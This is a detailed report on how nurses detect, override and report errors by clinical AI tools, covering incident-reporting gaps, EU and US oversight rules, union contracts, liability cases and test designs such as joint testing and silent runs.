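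The hospitals had definitely captured the remaining 94 events, or 35%. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five of those, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Hospitals investigated few of the captured events and made improvements after even fewer, according to the office's *Adverse Events*.

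Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, even though all of them had harmed patients. Hospitals did worse in 2012, when the inspector general found that they missed 86% of events, according to TechTarget. Nurses have even less reason to report an AI error they catch in time, because it usually harms nobody. In *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital*, only 22% of staff said they would consistently document an error caught before it reached the patient.

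Nurses file most hospital incident reports. They wrote 89% of the 17,231 reports at the hospital studied in *Extracting Safety-II Factors From an Incident Reporting System by Text Analysis*, and physicians wrote 3%. At another hospital, described in *Significance of incident reports by medical doctors for organizational transparency*, nurses filed 30,392 reports over four years and doctors filed 2,943. The gap was smaller for the reports between organisations covered in *Interorganisational Patient Safety Incident Reports*, where nurses filed 59% and physicians 20%.

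Nurses report more errors than doctors partly because hospitals employ more nurses. But in one Kenyan hospital, 73% of the nurses who had encountered an error in the past two years had used the formal reporting form, compared with 24% of the doctors. People interviewed for *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* described an unspoken expectation that nurses would take the lead in reporting. There is therefore a good chance that an AI error will go unreported if a nurse doesn't report it.

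Yet in *Patient Safety Culture*, a 2024 study, 82% of nurses said they had filed no reports in the past year. Nurses interviewed for the study said the form was complicated and they lacked time to complete it, and some did not know the reporting system existed. They also tended not to report mistakes that had no serious consequences or that a colleague had made. The tendency not to report colleagues' mistakes could matter for AI too, because reporting a wrong AI-drafted note may mean reporting the colleague who filed it.

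Fear of blame also discourages reporting, whether or not the law protects nurses from retaliation. The patient safety nonprofit ECRI included poor reporting of harm and a culture of blame in its 2026 list of leading concerns, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List*. *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents* notes that several publications also attribute underreporting to a lack of direct feedback. A nurse who reports a faulty alert and gets the same alert a week later has little reason to report it again.

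Nurses often report errors informally. Nearly all the Kenyan nurses who had encountered an error (99%) had done so, for example by word of mouth. That can be enough to protect the patient, but the hospital can't count errors reported this way.

### Reports that do not mention AI

A nurse can also report an incident without knowing that AI contributed to it. A predicted risk may appear in the chart beside measurements that people took, and a finished summary may not show that software drafted it. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) lists failure to tell users what to do about an AI error as a safety problem in itself. Training may not tell them either, since *NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) found that incident reporting is often peripheral or absent in existing frameworks for teaching people about AI.

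The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. For its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI.

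Staff were using the tools for patient care, although the VA could not measure how much. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes. The inspectors cited a study of AI-generated clinical text in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented information, and 44% of these inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that rate, 1,000 notes of 20 sentences each would contain about 300 inventions, 132 of them serious. The VA's tools may do better or worse, and staff probably correct many errors, but there were very likely some to report.

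The reporting system made AI errors hard to identify. It had no AI category, and the VA could not trace which records AI had helped write. A patient safety manager might also classify an incident by what happened to the patient, so if an AI summary omitted an allergy, the report might describe only a medication error. The VA's National Center for Patient Safety asked in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, made no formal decision. After the inspector general issued a warning in January 2026, the VA agreed to start monitoring AI risks and training staff to report them, with a target date of April 2027.

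*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) describes a preliminary search of Pennsylvania's patient safety database for events involving AI. Very few reports described AI as a cause or contributing factor, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency where Taylor works. Health facilities in the state filed 326,672 reports in 2025, 96% of them about incidents that did not count as serious events, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026).

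In most of the reports in Taylor's limited sample, AI had prevented or detected a problem, for instance by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. In some, software predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff could not arrive before the patient fell. A few described AI as the cause of a problem. In one case, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to identify an urgent finding.

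The sample probably makes AI look better than it is. Someone reporting a missed scan finding has a reason to mention the AI that found it. But a clinician who followed a wrong recommendation may not discover the mistake until much later. Searches also miss reports that don't use the term "AI" or name an AI product, so the Patient Safety Authority asks staff to include both in their descriptions.

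Safety specialists can struggle to recognise AI errors too. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small and selective to estimate how common such errors are, but the share of respondents who were unsure suggests that many would go unreported.

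### Getting a report to someone who can fix the tool

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Under this guidance, hospitals should record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident systems. They should then send details without names to a patient safety organisation or similar body, and use the regulator's system if the tool is a regulated device. They should also have a clear channel for reports to the vendor.

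Reporting to the independent body is voluntary and blinded, so other hospitals can learn from an event without finding out where it happened. This may persuade hospitals to share embarrassing cases. But the reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many cases hospitals don't report. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) also concluded that the existing network had fallen short in helping hospitals learn on a national scale. ECRI has opened its own reporting route for AI errors and promises to tell everyone who submits a report what its investigators found, which could help with the lack of feedback.

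Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is trying to connect nurses' reports to the people responsible for its software. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes a new flag in Duke's safety reporting system for incidents involving AI, and a central inbox for other problems with the tools. Clinical reviewers who understand AI help investigate alongside whoever is accountable for the tool, so a complaint can reach someone able to change the model. The article gives no figures for reports received or models changed, so it does not show how well this works.

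MedStar Health also lets staff report AI problems through its safety system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, called this "a weak solution" because staff may attribute an AI problem to something else. He also described a simulation in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. Staff cannot report errors they do not notice, so MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools.

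When a hospital buys its software, the vendor usually has to correct any errors. Ratwani said contracts for electronic records typically leave liability with the hospital, and he sees the same happening with AI. A vendor with little to lose from an error has less incentive to investigate a report of one. The review by El Arab and colleagues found no study of AI agents that evaluated accountability after an error.

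### What reaches the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. Researchers find reports about AI by matching the FDA's list of AI devices to its public database of these reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices.

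Two products accounted for 594 of those reports. One identifies bacteria in laboratory samples and the other measures blood glucose with a phone app, so the data contain little about software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. None of the reports recorded the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting it was a health professional. The database therefore cannot show how many AI errors nurses have reported.

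Lyell, Wang and Coiera (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports to the FDA on devices that use machine learning. Most (82%) involved problems with acquiring the data that the AI needed, and 16% involved harm to patients, according to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. Users had recognised the danger and intervened in only 4%, or about 11 reports over six years. This is the closest the FDA data comes to a count of the errors that users caught, but they almost certainly caught far more that nobody reported to the FDA.

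The FDA's reporting rules work better for broken equipment than for bad predictions. The Patient Safety Authority describes a Pennsylvania nurse who noticed at about 10 p.m. that her pager was not receiving heart monitor alarms. She sent test messages to her colleagues' pagers, found that none worked, and assigned a nurse to watch the central monitor. She then alerted the engineers. The failure was hospital-wide, and no other unit had noticed it. The pagers were working again by 12:30 a.m.

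A nurse can't test a risk score this way. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The device may be working properly, because 20 of every 100 patients with that score should be healthy. If 70 of the 100 are healthy, the device is badly wrong, but someone has to examine the whole group to find out, and incident reports describe one patient at a time. Staff may also ignore a tool they find useless, and the rules don't normally treat that as a malfunction.

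### Why few reports do not mean few errors

The number of reports about an AI tool depends on how staff respond to its errors as well as how many it makes:

reports naming AI = errors × share noticed × share of those reported × share of reports that name AI

The table compares two hypothetical tools used equally often.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that staff notice | 40% | 80% |
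| Share of noticed errors that staff report | 5% | 50% |
| Share of reports that name AI | 10% | 75% |
| **Reports naming AI** | **2** | **30** |

Tool A makes ten times as many errors as the other tool but has one-fifteenth as many reports. A hospital that chose between them by the number of reports would pick the worse one. If it trained its staff to recognise AI errors and reports rose, it could also mistake better reporting for declining safety.

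Real reports are just as hard to interpret. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products with the most reports may simply have diligent manufacturers. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both were for failing to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could be fatal if it happened again.

Recalls provide a partial test of whether a lack of reports means a device is sound. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for problems with 903 AI devices in the FDA database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. Recalls were ten times as common among devices with a report or notice (21 of 77, or 27%) as among those without (2.7%). Some of the reports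 may have followed the recall, and matching by name may have missed others. Reports are a useful warning sign, but a hospital that waited for one before acting on a recalled device would have had no warning for about half of them.

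## Who may override, and who is blamed

Override logs and incident reports also record who made a decision, which matters when a patient is harmed. A nurse may face discipline, a lawsuit or the loss of her licence if she wrongly overrides the software or follows advice she should have rejected. The American Nurses Association holds nurses accountable in both cases, but few of the nurses whom AI had steered against their judgment told National Nurses United that they were free to override it.

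### What the EU AI Act asks of the overseer

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets rules for human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
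- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Together these articles cover most steps of a nurse's check, but only for the people the hospital assigns. Neither article requires the hospital to assign the nurse who receives the alert. It could assign a physician, or a committee that reviews the tool once a month, and leave the nurse with an alert and a protocol. Article 14 also concerns what the software must allow. It does not stop an employer from disciplining a nurse who overrides the software, although national employment law might.

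Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the developer has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the hospital, where workload and habit affect how people use the tool. The duty is also hard to enforce because a regulator would have to show that bias affected a decision, which often means knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on the bias, and to hold hospitals accountable as well as developers.

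Knowing that people over-trust software may not help much, because a nurse still has to work out which alert is wrong, and participants in the Ohio State experiment could not do that reliably. The Act sets a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. This rule requires an actual check, while the rest of Article 14 requires only that a check be possible. A similar rule would rarely work for sepsis alerts, because two people could seldom confirm one in time.

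### Which hospital tools count, and from when

Medical AI is high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this applies to the vast majority of AI medical devices, including clinical decision-support software, but may not apply to some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves. A sepsis or deterioration score would therefore normally be high-risk, while software that only drafts notes usually would not, because it is not normally a medical device.

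Annex III, a separate list in the Act, includes systems for emergency patient triage and systems that evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Some software that manages nurses could therefore be high-risk even though it gives no advice about patients.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The industry group MedTech Europe had wanted medical technology to fall under device law alone, and said in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the deal was not the outcome it sought.

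Older software may be exempt from the duties for much longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and new copies of the same model are treated as already on the market. A private hospital could buy an unchanged sepsis model in 2029 and have no duties to its nurses under Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption may matter less because developers often update their models, but that depends on which updates regulators treat as significant.

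The Commission can also relax some requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which ones. It could ease the developer's duty to design for oversight (Article 14) but not the hospital's duty to assign competent people (Article 26). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could go further. Taylor Wessing says it would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

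The July amendments also weakened the general training duty. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Only assigned overseers are still entitled to the competence and training that Article 26 requires, so a nurse has a lot to gain from being named as one.

### The FDA's assumption that professionals can review the basis

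A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration explains this in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026. Developers can help meet the condition by describing the software's logic, data and testing in plain language.

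A nurse with five patients might get a sepsis alert at 3 a.m. that lists a fast heart rate and low blood pressure as the main reasons. She can confirm both in a minute or two, but this shows only that the inputs are correct. To judge the recommendation, she would need to know how the model combines them, how often it is right about patients like hers, and what it has left out, such as a dialysis catheter. She will not learn that at the bedside from a description of the training data.

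The FDA partly accepts this objection. Its guidance classifies software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, because a professional making a time-critical decision may have no time to review the basis for a warning. The tools that nurses have least time to check should therefore go through FDA review. That review covers the product and may include tests with users, but it does not give nurses the authority to reject an alert or the time to assess one.

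For less urgent software, the exemption depends on the developer's intention, which may not match what nurses do. A program that recommends a dressing from a nurse's written description of a wound, for example, could meet the condition even if every nurse accepted its advice without reading it. The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues also showed that people can have the information in view and still not use it well.

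### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a bill in the US Senate, would directly address nurses' authority to override software. It would apply to anyone who employs health professionals, including health insurers. It defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. Its definition of software includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, so it would also cover simple rule-based sepsis alerts.

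Employers would have to let a professional override the software in good time whenever she judges this appropriate for the patient and it is within her scope of practice. They would have to tell staff where they use such software, and train them in how it works, its likely biases, and when and how to override it. Each employer would also need a committee that meets at least every quarter to review the policies. At least half its members would be non-managers, including union representatives where there is a union.

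The bill bans retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, a worse work schedule or a poor performance review. Kaiser call-centre nurses say their scores fell when they followed their own judgment instead of the software. If they are right, this provision would apply to them. An employee could sue for up to three times her losses, and the Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation, or ten times that for repeat violations.

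The bill would bar employers from sharing data on how often a particular nurse overrides the software, or on groups small enough for individual nurses to be identified. The ban does not apply in malpractice, negligence and other legal proceedings, so a patient's lawyer could still use the data. Employers also could not punish a nurse for disagreeing with the software, but the bill explicitly gives no protection against a malpractice claim over an override, so a court could still hold her responsible for the result.

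Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the bill with Richard Blumenthal on 9 October 2025. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate health committee that day and lists no action since. Both chambers are very unlikely to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when it would otherwise lapse.

Supporters argue that professionals often cannot override AI, or risk sanctions if they do. Mary Turner, president of National Nurses United, says in *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025) that employers want to replace nurses' clinical judgment with AI to cut staff. The union's interest in jobs does not make the argument about overrides wrong. A nurse who expects to be punished for overriding an alert has a reason to follow it even when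 she thinks it is mistaken, and training alone will not remove that reason.

One objection to the bill is its cost. Training 1,500 nurses for two hours each would take 3,000 hours, or nearly a year and a half of one full-time nurse's work. A large hospital could manage that, but the bill doesn't exempt small employers, so a clinic with four staff would also need a committee that meets every quarter. Employers might also settle weak claims to avoid legal costs.

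A more serious objection is that the bill would protect nurses who dismiss correct advice, as some at UC San Diego did with sepsis alerts. A hospital could still discipline a nurse for a careless examination, but she could claim that she was really being punished for the override, and managers might decide that even retraining her was too risky. The ban on sharing data could also make it harder to find patterns of mistaken overrides. On a night shift with three nurses, figures for the whole unit might identify individuals.

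The bill lets employers review how the software performs, and its malpractice exception still gives nurses a strong reason to be careful. The bill would be safer if it also required employers to find out how many overrides catch errors by the software.

### State laws

States have passed narrower laws. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a physician or other qualified professional makes the decision. The law limits insurers' use of algorithms but does not cover nurses who disagree with a hospital's alert. Oregon has barred AI from using the title of nurse since January 2026.

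Other state laws also rely on a human reviewer. California's AB 3030 requires health facilities to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed it. In Texas, SB 1188 allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they act within their licence, review the records the AI creates and tell the patient they are using it. Neither law requires employers to set aside time for the review. The Texas law makes a practitioner responsible for checking AI's work but does not give her the right to depart from her hospital's protocol.

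### What nurses have won in contracts

Unions have moved faster than legislators. On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract that covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". This is a summary of the agreement, not the clause itself, and it does not establish whether a nurse may dismiss an alert without asking a supervisor, or what happens if she is wrong.

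The New York contracts came after a strike by about 15,000 nurses at three hospital systems. The most detailed account of a clause comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which accuses the union of settling for too little. It reports that a nurse at NewYork-Presbyterian who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use her own clinical judgment. The Lamp, an Australian nurses' magazine, also says the safeguards concern clinical judgment.

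Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis flag, could have pointed to such a clause when the charge nurse cited the protocol. His patient would still have needed a doctor to order a different treatment. And if a supervisor ignores the clause, the nurse can usually only file a grievance, which the union and hospital will settle long after the shift.

Some contracts give nurses a say before an AI tool reaches the ward. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. The 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina bars AI without the union's approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew, though such a veto can block good tools as well as bad ones.

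A right to use clinical judgment is also worth less if fewer nurses remain to use it. Montefiore, one of the three New York systems, agreed to AI safeguards in early 2026. By July it was cutting 12 nursing jobs, and the union blamed AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

### An override that ended in a conviction

The best-known prosecution of a nurse over an override involved a drug-dispensing cabinet, not AI. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to the cabinet to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. The cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam, and Vaught could not find it. She used the override function, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey stopped breathing, and she died the next day.

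Vaught admitted the error at once. The state nursing board at first took no action but revoked her licence in 2021. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Vanderbilt settled with the patient's family and faced no criminal charges.

Vaught's use of the override became part of the case against her, although overrides were common at the hospital. "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day," she told the nursing board. She said delays in the hospital's systems made overrides necessary. A hospital official testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks earlier.

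In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch at Duke, used the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a system they barely control fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

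The Vaught case fits this idea only partly. The cabinet let a nurse take out a paralysing drug by typing two letters, and the hospital's routines made overrides normal. But Vaught also missed a warning on the vial's cap, and she had to mix the drug from a powder, although Versed comes as a liquid. A nurse who follows a hidden and mistaken risk score because a protocol tells her to would be a much clearer example.

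The American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting mistakes could discourage nurses from reporting them. Kentucky responded to the case in 2024 with a law that protects health workers from criminal charges over errors in care, except for conduct such as gross negligence. The law does not stop patients from suing or a board from acting against a licence.

### What courts have decided and what lawyers expect

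The verdict against Vaught sets no precedent for how courts should treat a nurse who overrides AI. The jury judged only her conduct, and she overrode a safeguard on a drug cabinet, not an AI recommendation.

Courts have long held that nurses must sometimes challenge a more senior colleague's decision. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital where an 18-year-old lost his leg after a doctor put it in a cast. The court said the jury could have found that the nurses should have noticed the failing circulation, told the doctor, and gone to the hospital's management if he did nothing. By the same reasoning, a nurse who sees a patient getting worse probably could not defend doing nothing by pointing to software's low risk score, though the court was not considering software.

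There is no well-known ruling on a nurse who followed or rejected clinical AI. When Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reviewed the case law in 2024, they had to rely largely on 51 cases about injuries involving software in general. Lawyers therefore mostly reason from ordinary negligence law, which asks what a reasonably careful nurse would have done. The table shows how that standard would apply to a nurse who used clinical AI.

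| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse followed it** | Little reason for a claim | Patient may say she should have used her own judgment |
| **Nurse overrode it** | Patient may say she ignored a warning, and the log may prove it | Little reason for a claim, and perhaps no record of the catch |

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that doctors are safest from lawsuits when they follow standard care, whatever the AI recommends. They expected this to change if using AI became part of standard care. The change may come sooner for nurses, because a hospital that writes an alert into its protocol gives a patient's lawyer written evidence of what the nurse should have done.

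An experiment with mock jurors suggests that ignoring an AI warning would count against a nurse. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave participants a short written case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. The figures may not apply to nurses, or to real trials. But if nurses expect jurors to react this way, their safest choice is to pass every alert to a physician, including those they believe are false.

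A nurse's employer normally pays for her negligence at work, and patients have more to gain from suing a hospital than a nurse. But a nursing board can investigate her even if nobody sues, and the hospital cannot take a licensing penalty for her. Vaught lost her licence eight months before the jury convicted her.

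## Designing the human check

Most proposed remedies fix only one or two steps of the check, so a hospital should find out which step is failing before it pays for a remedy. For example, a legal right to override an alert does not help a nurse tell which alerts are wrong, and a charge nurse who can insist on the protocol can cancel out the benefit of a better display.

### Testing before launch

A hospital can find out which errors its nurses miss by testing the nurses and the software together. Morey, Rayo and Woods, whose Ohio State participants did badly with misleading predictions, call this method Joint Activity Testing. Nurses work through some cases where the tool does well, some where it does moderately well and some where it fails. The testers report the three results separately because an average can hide rare, severe failures. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in AI Frontiers that organisations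 should do this testing before using AI in any safety-critical setting.

Testers have to pick cases deliberately because good software rarely fails on ordinary ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. A nurse who tested a tool with that error rate on 20 ordinary cases would have a 63% chance of seeing no errors.

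Joint testing takes expertise, and it is slower and more expensive than testing software alone. The three researchers say every test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities. That is evidence that the method finds problems, but not that patients fare better afterwards. They also warn against just patching each fault, since a patch can introduce new ones. The test should include nurses who do the job in question. Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise told Hagland that redesigning emergency triage takes a triage nurse as well as an informatics specialist.

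A short test cannot show how nurses will behave after a year with the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that advises people, and only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They split the effect of a tool into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

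Suppose nurses make the right decision 80% of the time without a tool, 86% the first time they use it and 82% after months of use. The immediate effect is +6 points and the habituation effect is −4, so a one-day test would show three times the lasting benefit of 2 points. To measure both effects, Wang and Baiocchi would give some staff the tool throughout, give others none, and have the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. Taking the tool away also shows whether nurses' own skills have declined. This design gives less precise estimates, so a trial may need more nurses.

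Before staff start using an AI tool, a hospital can run it silently, recording its output without showing it to them. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, with a model that predicts how long children will stay, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers used a silent run to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

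A silent run measures accuracy more cleanly than live use does, because the alerts cannot change patients' care. It also lets a hospital estimate how many alerts to expect, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out. But it does not show how nurses would respond to the alerts, and if the tool is good, patients go without its help for those months. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, cites research that found no formal guidance on how to conduct a silent run.

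### Setting the threshold by staff time

Once a hospital knows how many alerts each threshold produces, it can compare them with the number its staff can investigate:

warnings per shift = nurses × spare minutes each ÷ minutes per check

If 20 nurses can each spare five minutes and each check takes ten minutes, they can investigate ten warnings. The table applies that limit to the three thresholds from the earlier example, in which 5 of 100 patients have the condition.

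| Threshold | Warnings | Correct warnings | Sick patients found if staff check ten at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 7.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Original | 18.25 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Lower | 33 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Nurses find the fewest patients at the most sensitive setting because they leave most of its warnings unchecked. If they checked the highest scores first, they would find at least about three patients at any of these settings, so ranking the warnings may help more than changing the threshold. These figures come from arithmetic rather than a trial, and real nurses do better than chance at choosing which warnings to check. A higher threshold also leaves more sick patients without a warning.

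### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A nurse who makes a judgment before seeing the software's answer can compare the two. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 members of the public read witness statements and judge how likely a defendant was to be guilty, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who saw its assessment first.

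But the benefit did not last once the first group saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's assessment first. In the two cases where the AI was right, judging first was a disadvantage. Only 35% of the first group judged both correctly, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. A hospital that asks nurses to decide first should therefore save the first answer so that a later one can't overwrite it, and show it to whoever settles a disagreement.

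In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that it made little difference whether 70 US physicians answered written cases before or after seeing the AI's advice. They averaged 82% when they answered first and 85% when they saw the advice first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant, though physicians who saw the advice first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial is better evidence of how much time answering first adds than of whether physicians catch errors. Among participants who followed the instructions, answering first added about a minute and a half per case.

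Other evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three ways of forcing people to think first did not reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people often found the most effective of these methods frustrating. A nurse who has to fill in an extra screen at every alert might soon do so without thinking.

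### Warnings and training

Warning people that AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which students or online volunteers classified pictures of fictitious tissue by colour. The AI was always wrong about one kind of picture, which people working alone rarely misjudged. The table shows how often participants got those pictures wrong while the AI was on.

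| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 (198 volunteers) | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3 (243 volunteers) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, one group was warned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group, told that 80% were correct, made errors on 20% of the pictures, not significantly different from either of the other groups. The second and third experiments used the same general warning, but it clearly worked only in the second. In the third, it may have helped after the AI was switched off, because warned participants were then no longer significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. However, they were not significantly better than unwarned participants either.

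In the third experiment, about 85% of the warned participants said they had noticed errors by the AI, yet the warned group still followed its wrong advice about a third of the time. Knowing that software makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people reject its wrong advice. Warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite research in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

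Longer training has not solved the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 85%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If all the harm came from the three flawed cases, the group's scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

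The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that automation bias persisted after training but not whether training reduced it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a similar difficulty among 185 medical students. AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated its influence higher than the other students did. Students who felt influenced by AI therefore could not easily tell whether it had made them more accurate.

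Giving 1,500 nurses 20 hours of training would take 30,000 hours. In the German wound experiments, nurses with certified wound training followed fewer wrong recommendations, which suggests that a hospital might do better to use some of those hours for training in the clinical task itself.

### Explanations that make checking quicker

Developers often add explanations so that users can see when the software is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not prevent this. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

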